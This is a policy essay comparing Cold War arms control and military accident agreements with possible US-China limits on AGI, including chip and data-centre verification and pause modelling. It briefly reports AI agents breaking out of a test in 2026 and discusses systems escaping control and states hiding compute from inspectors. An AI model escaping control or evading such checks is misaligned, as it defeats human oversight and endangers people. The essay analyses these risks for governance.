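The Cuban missile crisis did not slow the build-up. The Soviet Union had backed down partly because it was weaker, and its arsenal grew about twelvefold over the next 24 years. The American stockpile shrank after 1967, but mostly because the armed forces retired old air defence and battlefield weapons. The two countries' combined total rose from about 41,000 warheads in 1972 to about 63,000 in 1986.

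The number of warheads fell only after 1986. The 1987 treaty covered less than 5% of them and did not require either side to destroy the nuclear explosives inside. Most of the later reduction came from the end of the Cold War, when the two governments stopped seeing each other as the main threat. These figures support Sears, since deep cuts came only after the two governments feared each other less.

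Warhead counts may understate what the earlier agreements achieved. Without the 1972 treaty, each side would probably have built more warheads to get through the other's defences. They are also a poor measure of the risk of accidental war, which the hotline was meant to reduce.

### Where AGI differs

The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the 1987 treaty followed several crises. AGI has produced nothing as frightening as Cuba. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 alarmed many people, and Washington and Beijing have since announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, but Hegseth's department did not change its position on speed. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence of it. If the first convincing evidence is a system that nobody can stop, it will come too late for a treaty.

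Rendall fears that AI will repeat the nuclear pattern, in which the risk looks tolerable each year but adds up over time, although smaller accidents might serve as warnings first. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping superintelligence, who compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung makes them five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

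The two superpowers also already had the weapon they were limiting. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other, so agreeing to hold back one weapon did not leave either defenceless. Nobody is known to have AGI, and a general asked to forgo it would be giving up an advantage of unknown size without knowing whether the other side had done the same. But if Rendall is right about how technology becomes locked in, setting a limit before AGI exists would be easier in one respect, because there would be no arsenals to dismantle and fewer officers whose careers depended on the technology.

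Nuclear fear was also easier for soldiers to share than fear of AGI. The disaster they imagined was a war with the enemy, so a general could worry about the weapon and still worry about the enemy. But people could lose control of AGI in peacetime, in a company's data centre, with no enemy involved.

Finally, the treaties of 1972 and 1987 limited things that satellites could photograph or inspectors could count. Engineers still turned to what the agreements left out, testing underground when they could not test in the air and adding warheads when they could not add launchers. For AI, the easiest things to limit are chips and data centres. Capping those would give researchers a strong reason to get more from each chip, and Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

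## Whether restraint can be checked: the Baruch Plan, biological weapons and AI

On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause," the Center for American Progress reports. A Chinese minister could say the same about the Americans. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends on trust, and generals have good reason not to trust what an enemy tells them. Even if both governments were terrified of AGI, neither could safely hold back without a way to verify that the other had stopped.

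Inspectors could provide the missing evidence, but in confirming that a programme has stopped, they would also see other things. Someone searching an air base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2020 argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that this is why arms control is so rare. Inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating without helping the inspector's own armed forces too much, and for many weapons no level of access does both. The missile treaties of the 1970s largely avoided the problem because satellites could count silos.

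### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its physicist. The consultants did not think inspection alone would work. A reactor can produce electricity and plutonium at the same time, so inspectors would have to guess what each government meant to do with a legal plant.

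The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the mines, plants and materials needed to make a bomb, anywhere in the world. This would make inspection much easier, because any such plant the Authority didn't own would be evidence of cheating. The report deliberately left out penalties, to avoid suggesting that the Americans mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

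Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but insisted that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Most members sided with the United States, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection at the UN.

The order of steps was just as hard to agree on. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Baruch's plan had the United States reduce its stockpile in stages, making each cut only after the matching controls were in place. General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, had advised Baruch that an inspection system should be shown to work in practice before the country accepted any limit on its bombs. American officials also thought they needed the bomb because the United States was demobilising while Soviet troops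 remained in Europe.

Baruch presented the plan on June 14. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto.

Baruch's sequence required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, still had them. Gromyko's required the United States to disarm without assurance that the Soviet Union would keep its side of the agreement. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk.

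The Soviet delegation objected that inspection was incompatible with national security, according to Time, but softened this position in the autumn. One of its scientific advisers, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any kind of checking. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to his cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But these bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

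Baruch would not compromise either. Time's *Atomic Age*, a report from that winter, criticized him for treating the slightest change to his plan as sacrilege and giving Gromyko three days to accept the plan. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council.

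A more flexible negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed as well. Verification can reassure a government that is willing to stop, but Stalin was unwilling. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up his.

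The same dispute over what should come first could easily arise with AI. If both countries froze their most advanced models, the United States would keep its lead, and Chinese officials might see the freeze much as Gromyko saw Baruch's plan. If the United States had to open its laboratories first, Hegseth would probably object, as Eisenhower did.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

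On November 25, 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Melvin Laird, his civilian secretary of defense, had requested a review that spring. Congress had grown hostile to such programmes, partly because an Army nerve gas test appeared to have killed thousands of sheep in Utah.

The review found few military uses for biological weapons. They take days to work, drift with the wind and may infect the side that releases them. Nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Henry Kissinger, also argued from self-interest that because biological weapons are cheap, further American research might show poorer countries how to kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb could. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to produce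 the weapons, but Laird and most of the other officials involved disagreed.

Nixon's advisers thought the United States was better off without biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so verification seemed unnecessary. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, banned developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons but provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the accused state might have a veto. Soviet negotiators had long resisted foreign inspectors, and Western officials doubted that inspectors could tell a vaccine factory from a weapons factory.

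### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme when it signed the convention, and it greatly expanded the programme afterwards. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. By most estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people by the late 1980s, roughly half of them at Biopreparat. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise.

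In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory but could not prove it, and Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. He eventually led the team that disproved it in a 1994 study, which showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

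The West learned the size of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an effort far larger than Western agencies had imagined. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush pressed Gorbachev about it, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for producing vaccines. Alibek defected in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that year that the programme had existed.

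In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek says he had believed all along that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. Nixon had ended the American programme, but the people building Soviet weapons could not see that he had. Inspections in the 1970s might not have changed Soviet policy, since Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the weapons. But inspections would have made it harder for officials like Alibek to keep believing that they were only keeping up with the Americans.

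Later attempts to add inspections ran into the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. In 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. In 2001 the US government rejected a draft inspection system for all members of the convention, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defensive research.

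The Soviet biological weapons programme did surprisingly little damage to American security, because the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A general asked to give up AGI on similar terms would want to know what his country could fall back on if China cheated. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the United States could still rely on its nuclear weapons, as it could under Nixon, but it would have no fallback if AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage.

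### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement rely on chips, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals. They find that inspectors would have to watch known data centres, follow every new chip from the factory and find any computers a government had hidden.

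New chips should be the easiest to track. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory the chips need. If governments could not track a factory's output, they could in principle shut the factory.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Researchers at Epoch AI, an American institute, have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, not just who owns them, and Epoch has identified the buildings for only about 15% of them.

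How well satellites can help depends on the size of the site. The usual measure is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Size, in H100s | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, odd on so small a building |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

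One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. These results hold only if nobody is trying to hide the sites. If a government were trying, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000 H100 chips. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, since these estimates are based on public research.

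Hiding a large site would still be hard. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s under the sea, but other countries would have a good chance of noticing the ships that laid the power cables and the few factories able to make the pressure vessels. Data centers in mines or artificial caverns would be easier to maintain, and a government could pass off the digging as ordinary construction.

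Outsiders cannot see algorithms. A better training method may exist only in a few researchers' notes, and an engineer can memorise it and take it abroad. Outsiders also cannot see what a data centre is doing, since the building looks the same from above whether it is serving customers or training a new model. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi could rely on detecting a hydrogen bomb test, but a company can test an AI system without anyone outside the building knowing.

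Military computers are even harder to check. The government-owned computing centres in the Pentagon's 2027 request would do classified work, and American officers would be very reluctant to let Chinese inspectors inside. But if an agreement exempted these centres, Beijing would worry that the forbidden training had moved there. Rules on how armed forces use AI would be at least as difficult to check, because a software update could remove the person from a decision without changing anything an inspector might photograph. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this will work.

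### What inspectors could check now

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments don't need new technology to verify a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the leading AI companies of both countries, with access to buildings, internal messages, code and records of computer use. The inspectors could also use the companies' existing monitoring systems. This "Whole-Lab Inspection" could start as soon as both governments wanted it.

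The proposal would probably catch most cheating at the companies it covered. It would also show each side nearly everything the other knew about building AI, and American officials raised the same objection to biological weapons inspections in 2001. The country in the lead would lose more because it knows more. The proposal would suit governments so frightened of AGI that they no longer minded sharing secrets, but neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that much fear.

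Other researchers would rather prove that a company was obeying the rules without revealing how its models work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Ben Harack and colleagues, calls the conflict between transparency and security a central difficulty. It suggests installing special hardware in data centres to record what the chips do, and building a data centre that both countries have checked and trust. That centre could rerun samples of the recorded work and report only whether the results matched what the company had declared. Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such tools might prove, for example, that a company was using only a model that had passed certain tests, or that it was training with agreed code and data.

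Much of this equipment does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They say states could "eventually" use these methods to verify compliance. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario for an American-Chinese agreement, is more specific. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the necessary technology would take one to two years to develop, and the two governments would track 98.5% of chips.

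One or two years is not long for an arms control treaty, though the estimate comes from supporters of an agreement. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, which the two countries would have to conduct in a way that both trusted. Engineers on each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a back door in the equipment.

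The strictest draft treaty covers groups of chips far too small to detect from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of any group of more than about 16 H100 chips. That many would fit in a large cupboard, and detection by satellite becomes harder below 10,000. The treaty would therefore depend on governments declaring their chips, and on informers if they did not. Scher and his colleagues admit that it would mean giving up the American lead and might leak sensitive information, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

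A government also cannot vouch for companies it doesn't supervise. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. If Chinese diplomats asked today whether a particular laboratory had stopped training, American diplomats might have to ask the laboratory.

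### Better algorithms and the length of a pause

The main objection to counting chips is that AGI may stop needing so many. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If they cut the requirement to a third each year, a model that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 10,000 in two years and about 1,000 in four, when the building that housed them would be no more conspicuous than a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden computers would fail first, while inspectors could keep watching known chips for much longer.

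It may take a while before a small hidden site could train a dangerous model. Researchers test new algorithms on large computers, so limiting the computers should slow the algorithms too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how states might also check limits on the research itself. Even after training a dangerous model, a small hidden site would be less useful than a large one because it could run far fewer copies. Plan A assumes about ten years before governments could build computers that nobody could track.

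Supporters of partial checking argue that it is worth having even if it will not last. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart accept that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder, but they still expect several imperfect methods to work well together. A cheat who has to avoid detection through satellites, chip records and his own employees at once may decide not to try, and a few years' delay would give safety researchers more time.

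Gan, an economist, has tried to calculate how long such a pause could hold. In his model, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because it advances mostly by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have up to a year to discover the cheating and respond.

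But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A country that started cheating two years into the pause would catch up in less than six months. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months, while Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign.

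These figures come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out the danger of letting a rival's inspectors see military secrets. Generals would consider that danger too, so they would probably expect the agreement to fail sooner. But in Gan's scenario the agreement fails because the number of chips keeps growing. Limiting chip production as well would delay that failure, and chip factories are among the easiest things to inspect.

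A pause that ends badly could leave the world worse off than no pause. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* warns that unused chips may pile up during a pause like "dry tinder" and make development faster and more dangerous when it resumes. By then, governments might also have used up their lead and their voters' patience. The essay still says a simple slowdown is probably better than none, but it expects far more benefit from a well-managed one.

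### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" where attempts at arms control will fail. States could accept inspectors in nuclear power stations because the stations revealed little about their armed forces, but inspectors of AI would need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. The Oxford researchers hope their hardware would make most of this disclosure unnecessary, but the disagreement can't be settled until someone builds and tests the hardware.

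Vaynman and Volpe would rather have the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce their plan for making military AI recognisable. Members would audit one another's military systems, and countries outside the cartel would have to adopt its rules before buying advanced military AI from a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology, has worked similarly since the 1970s.

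Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from firms that stay out. The American chemical industry accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

The cartel would do little to slow a race to AGI, since its members could build systems as powerful as they liked as long as they labelled the military ones. It would mainly help each side judge what the other's armed forces had, which might calm some of the fears that drive both to arm. Even that requires audits of weapons, which military leaders might resist more than inspections of commercial data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects detailed rules for AI in weapons to face severe political obstacles.

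Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small and brief advantage and getting AGI first did not let a state eliminate its rivals. They think both conditions are likely to hold. A military leader who is racing because he believes AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage would disagree, and he would have no reason to join unless he changed his mind about AGI.

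## Agreements between armed forces to prevent accidents

Officers would more easily accept an agreement that, unlike the cartel Vaynman and Volpe describe, required no audits of their weapons. Armed forces have made several agreements whose only purpose is to prevent accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union made the best known of these because their warships kept colliding.

### Collisions at sea

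In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began operating far from home and harassing American ships. Its crews aimed weapons and searchlights at aircraft carriers, fired flares, and cut in front of the carriers as they launched planes. American pilots flew low over Soviet ships in return. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later ran the US Navy, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken".

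On May 10, 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* and a Soviet destroyer collided in the Sea of Japan. The next day another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* again. Gerald Ford, who led the Republicans in the House, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968, President Johnson instead proposed talks on safety at sea. A month later a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes over an American carrier, killing the bomber's crew, but the Soviet government did not accept the offer until November 1970.

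In a paper printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), the naval historian David Winkler examined why the Soviet navy wanted an agreement with the Americans. A Soviet captain had told an American delegate that the navy had grown too fast and had given missile ships to officers in their early thirties, whose judgement and ship handling worried its leaders. The navy was also the junior service in Moscow, and a formal relationship with the Americans would raise its standing. Soviet admirals were therefore partly afraid of what their own captains might do, and they could act on that fear without trusting the United States.

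U.S. and Soviet naval staffs negotiated the incidents-at-sea agreement in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed to practical discussions held away from political attention. The main dispute was over a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances between ships. The Americans refused, partly because fixed distances would have made intelligence gathering harder, and the Soviets gave way. The rules also did not cover collisions between submerged submarines, which spent much of their time following each other. Two such collisions occurred in the Barents Sea in 1992 and 1993.

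### The rules and the yearly reviews

John Warner, the civilian secretary of the US Navy, and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on May 25, 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on missile defence. Pedrozo (2012) sets out its main rules in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. A ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks on passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges. They must keep clear of ships launching aircraft, and use agreed signals when in sight of each other. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy could build or where on the high seas it could send them.

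The two navies handled complaints through their attachés and met every year to discuss them. They kept the meetings private, and the American staff had a stamp for papers that only the two sides could read. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, a Soviet admiral at one review admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The admiral would have found this much harder to say in public.

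The meetings continued even when relations were very bad. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans reported several violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the delegation went to Moscow. Soviet officers there repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans declined the more lavish entertainment.

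In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley recalled that he told the Soviets to "cut it out" and that they did, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

### Whether the rules worked

Pedrozo says that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. His figures come from an article published decades later, and the rules may not explain the whole drop, because relations between the two governments were improving anyway. The agreement faced a harder test during the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between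 them.

Particular complaints also appear to have changed behaviour. John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the Navy, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, the Soviets stopped it. The Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviets, since he was persuading Congress to pay for a fleet of almost 600 ships. Given that buildup, the agreement evidently did not stop the naval competition.

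The agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about where ships had a right to be. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea. The Americans claimed a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, and the Soviets denied that they had one. Rules for passing safely could not settle that dispute, and the United States and China have had a similar one for decades.

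### Locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals can also share technology that makes their weapons safer. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft and very few Americans guarding them. American engineers were developing a lock, later called a permissive action link, that would prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by higher authorities. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

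Some officers worried that a lock might stop them from firing when ordered to. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set a launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the code could not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

American officials wanted the Soviet Union to know about the locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans, while a lock would not make a Soviet bomb any more destructive. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. The Soviet Union did develop its own controls, though it had its own reasons to, since the Party closely monitored its generals.

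In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this episode with later ones and argues that a state's willingness to help a rival depends partly on how complicated the technology is. The Americans could convey the idea of a simple lock in a speech and leave Soviet engineers to design their own. Later locks were built deep inside the weapon. To teach another country to make them, engineers from both sides would have had to work together for a long time, which might have revealed how the warhead worked.

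That problem arose with China in the 1990s, when American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together on nuclear security. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China came late to nuclear science and safety and was "eager to learn". Chinese specialists were interested in permissive action links, but the Clinton administration would not share them, partly because it feared revealing secrets about weapon design. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing such secrets, and cooperation between the laboratories collapsed.

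The refusal probably did little harm at the time, because China kept its few warheads apart from its missiles. A lock would matter more now that China has hundreds of warheads and is thought to keep some missiles ready to fire, but it would also be harder to arrange. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit, says strategic competition has since "derailed" official cooperation. In July 2026 the centre hosted a meeting of non-government experts instead.

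### Washington and Beijing

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministers signed an agreement to hold regular talks on safety at sea. American negotiators avoided calling it an "incidents at sea" agreement because they did not want to treat China as a Cold War enemy. Like the 1972 American-Soviet agreement, it provided for yearly meetings, but it left out the signals that captains used to explain what they were doing.

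On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan, and China held the crew for 11 days. Washington said the flight was lawful because it took place outside Chinese territorial airspace. Beijing said American spying so close to its coast threatened its security. Officers discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement that September but could not settle who had the right to fly there.

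American officers disagreed about whether a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement would help. Admiral Timothy Keating, then about to take command of American forces in the Pacific, favoured one in 2007. In 2011 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Gary Roughead, said that the ordinary international rules were enough. Pedrozo, a retired Navy lawyer, agreed and pointed out that a deal between navies would not cover the fishing boats and other civilian vessels that did much of the harassing. In 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules for encounters between ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft.

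Talks between the two militaries helped in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared that the United States was about to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea. Magnier reports in *Unanswered phones, missed signals* that the PLA raised its readiness. American officials used defence channels to assure China that no attack was coming, according to the International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). The reassurance was at least as useful to China as to the United States.

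But China has repeatedly broken off military contact to protest against American policy. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, it cancelled maritime safety talks and other military meetings. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who refused to speak to him. "That's really dangerous," Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress (Seldin, 2023, *China Seen Risking Escalation With Spy Balloon Silence*). That autumn the Pentagon counted nearly 300 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American and allied aircraft over two years, according to an article on the 315th Airlift Wing's website.

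Xi agreed to resume military talks when he met President Biden in November 2023, and the maritime meetings restarted the following spring. They have since become slightly more resilient. In November 2024 China refused a meeting between defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead, according to Nghien Cuu Bien Dong's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*. The two sides met again in Hawaii in November 2025. *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, calls the exchanges "candid and constructive".

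### The Chinese objection

American officials usually assume that both countries should want a working telephone line. The PLA suspects that the United States proposes such lines as an excuse for provocative activity near China, Pacific Forum (2022) reports. In this view, Washington ought to cut back its patrols, but safety rules let it send more at less risk because American crews know that officers will quickly sort out any accident.

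Some risk is therefore useful to Beijing. An article in Foreign Affairs (2023) argues that China stays silent to make Washington uneasy and get it to reduce its forces nearby. This strategy is rational for a country that objects to the patrols themselves. Soviet admirals had less reason to adopt it because their own ships followed American fleets around the world and needed the same freedom at sea.

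The strategy has not obviously worked, since American patrols continued while China refused to talk. It is also dangerous, because an unplanned collision could start a war that neither side wants. Even without such a strategy, calls may go unanswered because officials are reluctant to pass them on. Victor Cha, an American Asia specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor (*US-China conundrum*) that nobody in the Chinese system wants to carry bad news to a superior. That reluctance would make a phone line unreliable even if Beijing wanted one.

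### What armed forces could share about AI

If Ding is right, the United States and China should start with AI safety methods that engineers can explain without showing anyone their systems. They could tell each other how to isolate AI agents during a test, what warning signs preceded an accident, or who must have the authority to shut a system down. Close study of a dangerous model would be harder to share because researchers usually need access to the model itself, which either government might regard as a military secret.

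Some methods that make an AI system safer also make it more useful, a problem that the nuclear locks mostly avoided. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn the models into popular commercial products. An American method that stopped Chinese drones from attacking the wrong target would give the PLA better drones. Officers could reasonably share a way to stop a malfunctioning system while withholding a way to make it fight more accurately.

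Reporting AI accidents would be harder than reporting naval ones was. When two ships nearly collided, both crews saw it, so neither side gave away much by discussing it. A laboratory may be the only one to know that its system has escaped control, and a report could reveal how capable the system is. Reporting could most easily start with accidents that cross borders, because the victim already knows something has happened. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 would also need information from companies, whereas the admirals in 1972 commanded the ships they were discussing.

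Officers could do more about weapons they control themselves. The existing rules assume that a captain can read a signal and explain what he is doing. An uncrewed boat may be unable to do either, so the two navies could agree on how such boats should identify themselves and how far they should stay from other ships. Such an agreement would not limit AGI research, which is one reason both armed forces might accept it.

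### Whether a safer race lasts longer

The Chinese complaint about patrols also applies to a race towards AGI, because governments may race harder or for longer if shared safety methods make racing less dangerous. To see when this would matter, suppose that in the earlier worked example, with its original payoffs, shared methods reduce q, the chance that a single racer causes a loss of control, below 0.20.

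| q | Chance of disaster if both race | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40% | 50% | Stag hunt |
| 0.16 | 32% | 90% | Stag hunt |
| 0.10 | 20% | None is enough | Prisoner's dilemma |

Even the small improvement makes restraint much more fragile. At q = 0.16, a state loses only 2 points by racing against a restrained rival (68 instead of 70), but 18 by holding back against a rival that races (−16 instead of 2). Holding back is therefore its better choice only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will too. At q = 0.10, it does better by racing whatever the rival does.

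Even so, sharing is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that at q = 0.20 the two states would either both hold back or both race. If they were certain to race, reducing q to 0.10 would cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 20%. If they had an even chance of holding back, the risk without sharing would already be 20%. Sharing therefore increases the danger only if the two states were more likely than not to hold back without it. No serving American military leader has proposed holding back, so sharing looks worthwhile today on these numbers. It would be riskier during serious negotiations on a pause.

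These results depend on what leaders believe about q. A safety method that reassured a president but did not work would be worse than none, because it would encourage racing without reducing the danger. The story of the eight zeros, if it is true, shows how an armed force could officially keep a safeguard while disabling it.

Some historical evidence supports the worry. The partial test ban of 1963 weakened the pressure for a complete one, and locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe may have had a similar effect. The locks addressed Congress's concerns about who controlled the weapons, and the number of weapons there more than doubled during the 1960s, to about 7,000. NATO had other reasons for the increase, but the increase would have been harder to defend if members of Congress had still been finding poorly guarded bombs.

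Pedrozo similarly warns that a naval agreement like the one of 1972 would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and might help it win a larger share of the defence budget. Yet the Chinese navy has grown enormously since he wrote, without such an agreement, so its growth cannot have depended on prestige from a treaty.

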